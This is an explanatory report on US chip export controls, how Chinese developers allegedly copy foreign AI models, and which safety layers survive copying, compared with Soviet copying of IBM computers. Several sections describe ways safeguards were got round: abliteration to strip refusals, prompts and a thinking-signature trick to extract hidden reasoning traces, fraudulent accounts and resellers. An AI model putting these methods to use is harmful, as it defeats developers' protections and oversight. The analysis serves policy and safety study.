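# What happens to AI safety when states under export controls copy foreign models

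## Export controls, ways of copying a model, and layers of safety

Export controls are legal limits on selling technology abroad or giving foreigners access to it. Since October 2022, the United States has used them to keep its most advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making such chips, out of China. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at a given time, takes thousands of these chips running for weeks or months. A developer who cannot get enough of them has a strong reason to copy instead, by training a model on a foreign model's answers, building on a model that someone else has published, or stealing one.

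Copying a model raises a safety question as well as a commercial one. AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as for help making a nerve agent, and they also watch for customers who keep asking. A copy might inherit the trained refusals because they are part of the model, but it won't include the monitoring, which is done by people and software at the company. Most of the evidence on which safeguards survive copying comes from China, the main target of the controls and home to the strongest developers working under them.

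### Chip controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the arm of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. It covered advanced computing chips, computers containing them, chipmaking equipment and sales for use in supercomputers. BIS tightened the rule a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It said the purpose was to restrict China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to send advanced chips to a firm headquartered in China, even if the firm takes delivery in another country, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. In December 2024, BIS added more chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip, according to the law firm Covington's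 *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

The US then both tightened and loosened its controls. In January 2025, days before the Biden administration left office, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the "AI Diffusion Rule". It set up worldwide licensing for chips and added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training; whoever holds them can run and alter the model.) The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which left some exporters unsure what still applied. Quartz (2026) reported on the resulting question of whether Chinese AI companies had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. BIS responded in guidance on 31 May 2026 that the 2023 licence requirement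 had never lapsed. Four months earlier, though, BIS had loosened the terms for an older Nvidia chip, the H200. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for sales to China with case-by-case review.

Throughout this period, Chinese companies could rent computing time on chips they could not buy, because controls on shipping chips do not stop a data centre in Malaysia from selling computing time over the internet. Members of Congress had complained about this for more than a year, according to the Associated Press report *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026).

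The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, targets the rental of computing power. An exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that they are bound for a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than a frontier training run uses. Data centres that share work over a network count as one,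 so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work among them.

The requirement also applies to a data centre that bought its chips for other customers and later serves Chinese ones. Operators that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case, and it exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, with an exception for American companies that report them.

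BIS justifies these controls by the military and intelligence uses of advanced AI, including weapons development and cyber-espionage, not by how carefully Chinese developers make their models. The new rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on weights. The remaining controls restrict chips, the means of making them and large-scale rental. These restrictions may already be slowing Chinese developers, as sources told Reuters in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). They do not cover the answers a model gives to a paying customer, or weights that anyone can download.

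### How far behind Chinese models are

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, has published the most careful estimates of the gap. In April 2026 it tested V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI scores models with a method from school testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function. The chance is even when ability equals difficulty and rises towards certainty as ability increases. Fitting this to results from 35 models on 16 sets of tasks gives each model a single score. V4 Pro scored 800, and the strongest American model in the comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 1260. On CAISI's scale, this means that GPT-5.5's odds of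 success on a given task are roughly fourteen times V4 Pro's. The American model with the closest score to V4 Pro was GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro is level with American models only two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement with CAISI. V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, but they scored 44% and 78% on a programming test that CAISI had built and kept private. CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing any results, which is a good reason to prefer its estimate.

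A newer CAISI test suggests a smaller gap. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 has overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2. CAISI does not estimate a lag from this result, but the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, about six months after OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025. V4 Pro came out eight months after GPT-5.

Estimates of how far open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) trail the leading models in hacking ability run from about four months to seven. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, while earlier open-weight models had trailed by six to ten. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Alexander Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven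 months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, said that the old assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer holds in cybersecurity. Its main evidence is an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest model could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from five months earlier. That gap is close to the low end of Barry's estimate.

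Half a year is therefore a fair working figure for the overall gap in ability, but it doesn't measure how safe the models are. A model can match GPT-5.2 at mathematics and programming and still be much easier to misuse.

### How developers make a model, and how others copy it

Developers first pretrain a model, adjusting its weights so that it predicts each next word in a large body of text, which runs to trillions of words for a frontier model. The result, called a base model, has absorbed a lot of knowledge but has no consistent habit of answering questions or declining them. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, such as good answers written by people. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Refusals, the trained habit of declining harmful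 requests, come mostly from these later stages, called post-training.

Post-training can also add a lot of ability. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2 and said that both share a base model and that "every gain comes from post-training" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, so a good collection of another model's answers can improve a model considerably at that stage.

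Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The copier buys access to the teacher through an API, the interface by which programs send requests to a company's model, then sends it questions in bulk and trains the student on the responses. These may include reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that some models write before an answer. The technique itself is ordinary. Helen Toner (2026) pointed out in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that Google distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash series. The dispute is over competitors who distil a model against the seller's terms of service.

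Toner, who leads a security research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, stressed that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of training but cannot copy a whole model. The developer still needs its own staff and chips for the remaining phases. Toner sees strong evidence that Chinese companies use distillation but thinks it unlikely to be the main reason they keep up.

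Fine-tuning open weights starts from much further along, because the copier downloads a finished model and trains it on new data without having to ask or notify the original developer. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that users can alter a model like GLM-5.2, strip out its safety controls, and run it without any commercial provider, none of which ChatGPT customers can do with ChatGPT. The derivative model (one built by distilling, fine-tuning or copying another) may then circulate under a new name. American and Chinese companies build on each other's models, and the House committees' investigation was chiefly about American companies building on Chinese ones.

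An intruder can copy a closed model by stealing its weights, which for a leading model probably fill a file of several terabytes. Anyone who gets that file out of the company's network has the model, without needing the research team or spending the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. Toner calls such a theft difficult but possible. The thefts from AI companies and their suppliers listed in the testimony took research secrets, chip designs and training data, but no frontier model's weights.

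### Four places where safety can sit

The earliest layer of safety is leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Suppose a company removes from its pretraining text every paper that explains how to make a virus spread more easily between people. The finished model then has little information on the subject, so a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model answer what it would normally refuse, can extract little. This protection depends on how well the filter works, and a user can still give the model a missing paper.

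Model-level safeguards are protections trained into the weights, mainly refusals. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and the model refused most of them, even when testers used publicly known jailbreaks. But someone with the weights can alter the model itself, and CAISI warns that "abliteration", a way of editing weights to suppress refusals, and similar methods can remove refusals entirely. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that doing this to Z.ai's newest model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

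System-level safeguards are protections that the operator runs around a model, such as filters, usage monitoring and account bans. One common filter is a classifier, a separate program that reads requests and answers on a dangerous subject and blocks some of them. System-level safeguards can be switched off while the refusals trained into the model stay in place. CAISI used versions of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 set up this way to measure their full abilities, whereas the public versions have both protections. CAISI's copy of GLM-5.2 had no system-level safeguards to switch off, because CAISI had downloaded the weights and was running them on its own servers.

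Developer practice is what a company does before and after releasing a model, including testing it, publishing the results and responding when something goes wrong. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Z.ai judged GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Such a pause matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one because the developer cannot recall the weights after release.

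The way a model is copied suggests which safety measures the copy should keep. Anyone who obtains the weights gets whatever training put into them, including refusals and gaps in knowledge, and also the means to undo both. A distiller gets only the behaviour that appears in the collected answers, and one who is collecting material on mathematics or programming has little use for refusals and may well discard them. Stolen closed weights are a particular worry because the developer may have relied on filters and monitoring to catch what the trained refusals miss, and a thief would run the model without either safeguard. The entries below are expectations, still to be tested against experiments and measurements.

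| Route | Omissions from training data | Model-level safeguards | System-level safeguards | Developer practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation through an API | Few carry over; the student's own pretraining text largely decides what it knows | Some carry over, if the copier keeps refusals among the collected answers | None | None |
| Fine-tuning open weights | Most carry over, until new data fill the gaps | Most carry over at first; further training can weaken or remove them | None | Benefits of testing before release carry over in part; the altered model needs new tests |
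| Taking closed weights | All carry over | All carry over at first; the thief can remove them | None | Benefits of earlier testing carry over; later fixes and account bans do not |

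## What earlier copies of foreign hardware kept and lost

In the late 1960s, the Soviet Union decided to base its main line of computers, called Ryad, on IBM's System/360, a family of American mainframes. Customers could move from a small System/360 to a large one without rewriting any programs. Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland joined the project in 1969, and a second generation of Ryad was based on IBM's System/370. Western export controls restricted what these countries could buy, much as chip controls restrict China now.

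The CIA's once-secret *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) compares the Ryad computers part by part with the IBM machines they copied. The agency concluded that the Soviet bloc had followed IBM's design concepts successfully, had partly succeeded in the engineering, and had done worst at maintenance and software support, which IBM's customers relied on to keep their machines running.

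### What the Soviet bloc collected

Soviet planners wanted IBM's programs as much as its computers. V. K. Levin, who led the pilot project in 1967, recalls in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that nobody in the country was then seriously trying to write an operating system, the software that manages a computer and runs other programs. A machine with exactly the same structure as IBM's could use IBM's software instead. A commission settled on exact reproduction in January 1967, but supporters of British and German designs held out until the end of 1969. IBM's documents were more complete than its European competitors', and ordinary Soviet bookshops already sold some of its manuals in translation.

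Much of the collecting was legal. Some IBM computers reached the Soviet Union with export approval, and their owners could join SHARE, a club where IBM customers exchanged programs and advice. IBM supplied much of the software information, which people then regarded as public. The rest came through secret purchases. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) says that the Soviet Union covertly acquired an unknown number of System/360s in the mid-to-late 1960s, and that East Germany obtained an IBM computer or its main components around the same time. The bloc also bought machinery for making parts, including whole plants for printed-circuit boards.

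Ryad was one project supplied by a much larger Soviet effort to collect Western technology. US intelligence identified more than 30,000 pieces of Western equipment and 400,000 technical documents that Soviet operatives acquired in the five years to 1982, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites*.

The CIA concluded in a 1980 study that the documents, published and confidential, helped Ryad's developers more than the IBM machines did. A manual states what each instruction must do, and an engineer can meet that requirement with whatever parts are available. The machine shows how IBM met it with parts that Soviet factories did not make. IBM built the System/360 from hybrid circuits, which are small modules that combine separately made components, while Ryad used integrated circuits, in which a single piece of silicon holds the whole circuit.

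IBM's microcode was practically useless to Soviet engineers because their circuits ran at different speeds from IBM's. Microcode is the lowest layer of software, which breaks each instruction into steps that the circuits can carry out. There is some evidence that the designers of the ES-1020, one of the smallest Ryads, tried to use IBM's microcode anyway, which may be why the first machines failed. Soviet programmers then had to write their own microcode for each model.

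The CIA's two studies differ on how much East Germany gained from taking an IBM machine apart. In 1977 the CIA thought East German engineers had tried to copy IBM's physical layout and components. They had spent at least 7,000 person-years dismantling, measuring and analyzing to reach a production prototype of their model, the ES-1040, which behaved more like an IBM computer than any other Ryad. By 1980 the CIA had examined one of its circuit boards and found no Western board that matched it. The connector also seemed to be an East German design, and the processor used three ways of speeding up its work that no single IBM model combined. The engineers may have learned a great deal from the IBM machine, but they built their own design to do what IBM's did.

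Documents could also mislead. The Soviet designers of a large model, the ES-1050, used circuit boards with twelve layers of wiring, probably because Western engineers had written so much about the advantages of multilayer boards. American designers seldom used more than four layers for a comparable number of parts. They had lost enthusiasm after finding that each extra layer meant more faulty boards. The CIA suspected that Soviet readers, who had the publications but not the factory experience, had missed this change.

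### Which functions the copies reproduced

The first Ryads had the same instruction set (the basic operations a program can call on) and data format as IBM's System/360. They also used several of IBM's methods for keeping the processor busy, such as fetching instructions before they were needed.

The best test of such a copy is to run the original's software on it unchanged. An unmodified IBM operating system loaded on the ES-1040 and ran application programs without any problems. Hungarian engineers failed when they tried to run an IBM program on an ES-1020, which belonged to the same family and followed the same IBM architecture. The CIA took this failure as a sign that the ES-1020's designers had not fully duplicated IBM's logic, which a comparison of feature lists would not have revealed.

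Ryad's designers also copied much of the look of IBM's machines. They used similar cabinet colours and arranged the switches and lights on the control panels in much the same way, though only the East German models were finished to Western standards. Soviet programmers kept IBM's commands and system messages in English. This may have made the operating systems easier to develop, but some operators had to work with an English dictionary beside them.

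Copies of smaller computers had similarly mixed results. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) found that two Soviet minicomputers, the SM-3 and SM-4, ran software from the American company Digital Equipment without modification. The SM-1 and SM-2 used the architecture of a Hewlett-Packard machine but could not run Hewlett-Packard's programs.

### What lagged behind

Users of the ES-1020 and its successor, the ES-1022, reportedly had trouble with fires, and the CIA thought the circuit board material may have contributed. Western manufacturers had used safer materials and practices since the early 1960s, while the Soviet Union was apparently only beginning to adopt them around 1980. Power cabling and cooling also fell short of the standard at IBM installations. An instruction set does not specify fire-resistant board materials, so a computer can run IBM's programs equally well without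 them.

Chips had a similar problem. Soviet manufacturers copied a popular line of logic chips from Texas Instruments, and their first circuit diagrams were identical to the American ones. Later versions had an extra transistor. One transistor in the original circuit tends to switch off slowly, and American manufacturers fixed this by adding traces of gold to exactly the right part of the silicon, but the gold does not appear in the circuit diagram. Soviet factories probably could not place it precisely enough, so their engineers changed the circuit to reach a comparable speed. The CIA judged Soviet manufacturing methods to be five to seven years behind.

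The ES-1032, a later Polish model, suggests how much the chips mattered. It was nearly as fast as the Soviet ES-1033 but used little more than half the power and two-thirds of the floor space. Victor Przhijalkovskiy, one of Ryad's Soviet designers, concludes in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family* that only better components could explain this advantage, since all the models shared an architecture. He lists the ES-1032's chips under the Texas Instruments name.

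Even buying a complete factory did not guarantee the output. In December 1976, a Japanese company handed over a plant it had built in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, along with extensive documentation. The plant made plated-wire memory, which stores data on magnetically coated wires. It could produce 120 million bits of memory a year, but it made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months, under 5% of capacity. The CIA's 1985 study attributes the shortfall to the low quality of Soviet metals, not to the Japanese equipment. The Japanese company itself stopped making plated-wire memory in 1976.

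Users of the medium-sized Ryads complained of overheating and of frequent breakdowns in disk drives and other attached equipment. Some ES-1050s barely worked or did not work at all for long periods after installation. The CIA's 1977 report found that Soviet computers ran for 11 to 12 hours a day, while Western operators thought a computer had to run for at least 16 to 18 hours to pay for itself. Soviet computers also needed two and a half to three times as many staff as Western ones. The ES-1040 was again the exception. An American manufacturer examined one and considered it highly reliable.

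Self-diagnosis came late to the Ryad computers. Older computers had a switch and a light for every register (a small store for numbers in use), so that an engineer could trace a fault by hand. Around the time of the System/360, IBM and others replaced these with programs that test the machine and report the results. Ryad's designers removed the switches and lights too, but the CIA found no mention of microdiagnostics (fault tests built into the microcode) in any Ryad before the ES-1033, which entered production in 1976. The ES-1033's makers also claimed that it could help recover from errors. The bloc promised better self-diagnosis and error handling for the second generation, whose first models came out in the late 1970s.

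IBM's engineers visited customers, documented changes and passed complaints back to the people who wrote the software. Ryad's users had little of this. In 1985 the CIA still listed delayed maintenance, poor help with installation and inadequate feedback from users among the reasons for the Soviet lag. Anyone copying the computer and its manuals would still have had to build an organisation like IBM's to provide these services, in an economy that rewarded factories for meeting production quotas.

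The operating systems are the closest parallel to AI because they are software, and Soviet programmers had access to IBM's. Western experts nevertheless judged that duplicating them took about as long as IBM had taken to write them. Differences between the computers caused countless small faults. Managers struggled to motivate young programmers, who found translating IBM's software and documents tedious and could not easily learn from reading how to combine and test a large system. The finished software did not significantly improve on IBM's. The CIA attributed this partly to a shortage of skilled programmers and partly to a poor understanding of why IBM had structured its systems as it did.

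Soviet missile designers made up for some of the missing reliability with redundancy. Soviet missiles carried three computers that did the same job, where American missiles carried one. Individual computers failed during Soviet flight tests, but as of 1985 the CIA knew of no test that had failed because the group as a whole did. The Soviet military cared enough about reliability to pay for three computers in each missile, but civilian users of Ryad did not get that protection.

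### Whether copying lengthened the lag

The CIA's 1980 study predicted that the Soviet bloc would fall further behind. Because the bloc had committed itself to IBM compatibility, its designs might grow closer to IBM's, but the delay between each original and its copy would grow. The agency's figures from before and after that forecast use different measures.

| Study | What it compares | Soviet lag |
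|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1977 | Start of Ryad production against production of similar Western computers | Nearly 10 years |
| CIA, 1980 | General-purpose computers in the mid-1970s | About 7 years |
| CIA, 1980 (forecast) | Computers in use in the late 1980s, expected to match Western models of the early 1970s | Roughly 15 years |
| CIA, 1985 | First installations of both Ryad generations | 7 to 8 years |
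| CIA, 1985 | The same, allowing for quantity, quality and performance for the price | 11 to 12 years |

The lag, measured by date of first installation, hardly changed between the first and second generations. This counts against the forecast but isn't decisive, because the forecast concerned the machines people would be using by the late 1980s. In a 1985 study, the CIA still expected the American lead to grow by one to three years in all major computer technologies by 1986. *A Chip in the Curtain* (Wellman, 1989) reports outside estimates of 10 to 15 years for the overall computer gap in 1985.

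Later evidence from inside the programme is consistent with a widening gap in chips. Przhijalkovskiy writes that Soviet factories did not mass-produce matrix chips until the end of Ryad's third generation. These chips hold a standard grid of circuits that a manufacturer can wire for different jobs, and IBM's largest computers already had them in 1984.

Amdahl, Fujitsu and Hitachi also built their mainframes to run IBM's software. Amdahl's were often almost as good as IBM's best and always cheaper, according to *A Tale of the Mirror World, Part 2*, a popular history of Soviet computing. If copying IBM's architecture were enough to put a manufacturer ten years behind, these companies should have fallen behind too. They had access to the best chip factories, and their customers could go elsewhere.

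The CIA's own explanations support this. Its 1985 list of causes includes central planning, secrecy between institutes, production quotas and managers with little reason to take risks, all of which would have slowed a purely Soviet design too. These problems also affected production of a much simpler machine, the Agat, the original Soviet version of the Apple computer. Wellman cites a quoted price of $17,000, about ten times that of an Apple, and reports that high costs and poor quality control led the Soviet Union to abandon mass production.

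Copying itself added some delay. A developer who waits for a finished product starts after its maker has moved on to the next one, and Ryad's designers could not depart far from IBM's design without losing access to its software. IBM was also moving parts of its operating system into proprietary microcode, where outsiders could not easily read them. The CIA expected this to push Soviet collectors towards espionage against IBM itself. Still, the comparison with Amdahl and the Japanese companies suggests that most of the lag came from the copier's own factories and institutions.

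### How copying a model differs from copying a computer

The CIA estimated in 1985 that a team of engineers would need one to four years to reverse engineer an American microprocessor, but even a novice could start copying a computer program at once. Copying a model's weights is like copying a program. The copy keeps all of the model's refusals and gaps in knowledge, whereas no Soviet factory managed to copy an IBM computer so exactly.

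Soviet programmers who copied IBM's operating systems did not learn why IBM had written them that way, and they made no significant improvements to them. Similarly, someone who copies a model's weights gets the result of safety training without the training data, the failed attempts or the people who ran the tests. The original developer can draw on all of these to fix a new jailbreak, while the copier has to work out a repair alone or leave the jailbreak unfixed.

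Distillation is closer to how Ryad's designers used IBM's manuals to build compatible computers. The student model copies the teacher's behaviour but may differ in size and internal structure, as the ES-1040 had its own circuit boards. IBM's manuals listed every instruction, so East German engineers knew what their computer had to do. Developers distilling an AI model have no such list, only a sample of the teacher's answers, and the student is most likely to lose behaviour that rarely appears in that sample.

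The motives also differ. Ryad's users wanted computers that could recover from errors, and they complained about breakdowns. A model that lacks refusals doesn't break down but answers the request, and a customer may prefer that. A student model could therefore lack its teacher's refusals because its developer found them hard to reproduce or because the developer never tried. Better technical advice would help only a developer who wanted the refusals.

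Ryad suggests that visible function is easier to copy than the knowledge and upkeep behind it, which experiments on AI can test. If this holds for distillation, a student model should approach its teacher's scores in mathematics or programming before it matches the teacher's resistance to jailbreaks or to agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Copied weights should behave like the original at first, then fall behind as the original developer releases fixes. If a student's refusals held up as well as its programming ability, that would be evidence against the lesson from Ryad.

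A safety gap between a teacher model and its student would not by itself show that distillation caused the loss. East German and Soviet engineers copied the same IBM family, but only the East Germans' first model ran IBM's operating system unchanged and had a reputation for reliability. A fairer test would compare several developers who distil the same teacher, or train the same student with and without the teacher's answers.

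## The distillation disputes and what was collected

To study how distillation affects safety, researchers first need to know which developers distilled which models. Most of the public evidence comes from the American companies that own those models, which hold the logs and compete with the developers they accuse. Since early 2025, the number of Chinese developers accused has grown from one, DeepSeek, to eight.

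### The accusations in order

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that seemed about as capable as OpenAI's o1 and reportedly cost roughly $6 million to train. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. In February 2026, OpenAI told the House's China committee that DeepSeek employees had written programs to collect answers in bulk and got around its access restrictions by sending requests through other companies.

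Anthropic made a broader accusation the same month in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000, or 1%, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

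On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, that blamed foreign entities based mainly in China for "deliberate, industrial-scale" distillation. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), a critical Chinese analysis, notes that Kratsios accepted ordinary distillation as an essential part of AI development. The memorandum called for companies and government to share information and for officials to explore ways to hold the foreign distillers accountable. The State Department also told its diplomats worldwide to raise the matter with other governments.

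Anthropic also accused Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities, in a letter to two senators on 10 June. It said operators affiliated with the company had generated 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

Kratsios made the most specific claim about a single model on 22 July, when he accused Moonshot of covertly copying Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful generally available model, to build Kimi K3 (AFP, *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, 2026). The alleged method was large-scale distillation (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). The White House also said that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, a claim that Nvidia's head disputed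 (Stan, *White House*, The Next Web, 2026).

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun of distillation on an industrial scale. They called distillation the core of these companies' AI development, "not merely a supplement", and judged that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

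Anthropic gave its fullest account on 10 September 2026, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. It described campaigns by seven companies, including the phone maker Xiaomi and the AI company SenseTime, and called Alibaba's the largest it had measured. At the campaign's peak, Alibaba sent nearly three million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The table gives the figures from both Anthropic reports.

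| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July 2026 | Reasoning traces, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July 2026 | Reasoning traces, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | Coding, tool use |
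| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July 2026 | Reasoning traces, grading, politically acceptable text |
| Z.ai | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July 2026 | Reasoning traces, grading, hacking skills |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April 2026 | Coding sessions, grading |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count | Transcripts bought from resellers |

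Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so these companies used "transfer stations", resellers that run thousands of accounts under false identities and often keep copies of the traffic they relay. SenseTime bought such copies. MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. The reseller sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but not to any Chinese models.

Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. People who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi received Claude's answers, and Moonshot saved at least some of the conversations for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period.

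### What the collectors asked for

At least four of the seven companies in Anthropic's September report wanted Claude's reasoning traces. For a hard problem, a trace is better training material than a final answer alone because it also shows the student model the steps that lead to the answer. Anthropic therefore hides the full traces from customers, and the collectors put much of their effort into getting around this.

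In the simplest method, Alibaba attached a fixed instruction to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before it answered. DeepSeek had earlier given Claude finished answers and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind them. One company, which Anthropic does not name, tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick. Most failed, and the company used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

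Moonshot and DeepSeek found a weakness in how Anthropic hides Claude's reasoning. Claude's API returns a code, called a thinking signature, in place of the full reasoning trace. When a customer continues the conversation, their program sends the code back, and Anthropic's system uses it to look up the trace so that Claude can continue from it. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the code, opened a new session and got Claude to turn the code back into the full trace.

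The other main targets were coding and tool use, where a model runs programs, searches files or operates a computer instead of only writing text. MiniMax's campaign in the February report targeted these almost exclusively. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Xiaomi took its own customers' coding sessions, replayed them through Claude and kept the results. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of its MiMo model partly to gather such sessions.

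Several companies also used Claude to grade answers. In reinforcement learning, a program can score a student model's arithmetic, but a piece of analysis needs a judge. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, a list of criteria, so that the grades could serve as the score. Z.ai and Xiaomi also had Claude judge answers, and Z.ai used it to filter training data. This kind of training may not include any of Claude's own answers. The student model learns to produce answers that Claude grades highly under criteria the distiller chose. If the rubric rewards only correct and complete answers, the model gets no reward for refusing.

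DeepSeek's only request to Claude that had to do with restricting a model was for politically acceptable alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from subjects that China censors. A developer could collect refusals to help with weapons or malware in the same way, but neither Anthropic nor the US agencies report that anyone did.

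Claude rarely refuses ordinary programming problems, so training a student model on a million of its solutions will expose the student to hardly any of Claude's caution. Relayed customer conversations are more varied and must include some refusals, though DeepSeek mostly selected users of coding tools. Anthropic does not report how many refusals the collected data contained, or whether the companies discarded them.

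Z.ai's attempt to collect hacking skills shows that a model's safeguards can still limit what a distiller gets from it. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai's researchers turned public lists of software flaws into practice challenges and tried to collect Fable 5's solutions. Fable's strengthened protections against hacking requests spoiled the results, and Z.ai gave up. The researchers then collected answers from another American company's leading model and used Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Anthropic says the researchers chose these two models expressly because they judged the safeguards weaker. A distiller with several models to choose from can therefore collect each dangerous skill from the one with the weakest safeguards against it.

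Anthropic wrote in February that distilled models were "unlikely" to retain its safeguards, and in September that the safeguards "do not transfer". The September claim is certainly true of system-level safeguards such as filters and account bans. For refusals, it is a prediction, and whether it holds depends on the data used for distillation. Anthropic also said, without describing the experiments, that distilled models in its own research could help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contained little about either.

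### Chinese papers and military uses

Some evidence comes from Chinese researchers' own publications. Reuters reviewed more than 80 academic papers and patents, many compiled by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, and found that researchers at Chinese military institutions widely used distillation, according to the Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (1 August 2026).

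Researchers in Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write summaries of software code. They then trained a Chinese model on the summaries, because they considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. That model runs entirely inside military networks. At the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, researchers used Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to write training examples for a program that sorts social media posts for monitoring and content moderation.

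Two of the most alarming uses of distillation are weaker evidence of copying. The National University of Defence Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model to run on drones, where it could support navigation and targeting after communications fail. The Academy of Military Sciences did something similar with target recognition for drones, ships and unmanned submarines. Reuters does not report that either institution used an American model as the teacher, and engineers routinely distil their own large models into small ones.

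Refusals matter little for these systems. A program that labels ships in a video doesn't converse with users, so it has no requests to refuse. The code-summarising model does write text, but its owners run it on a closed network for a purpose they chose. Once the American models' answers have become training data, OpenAI can't stop their use by banning accounts.

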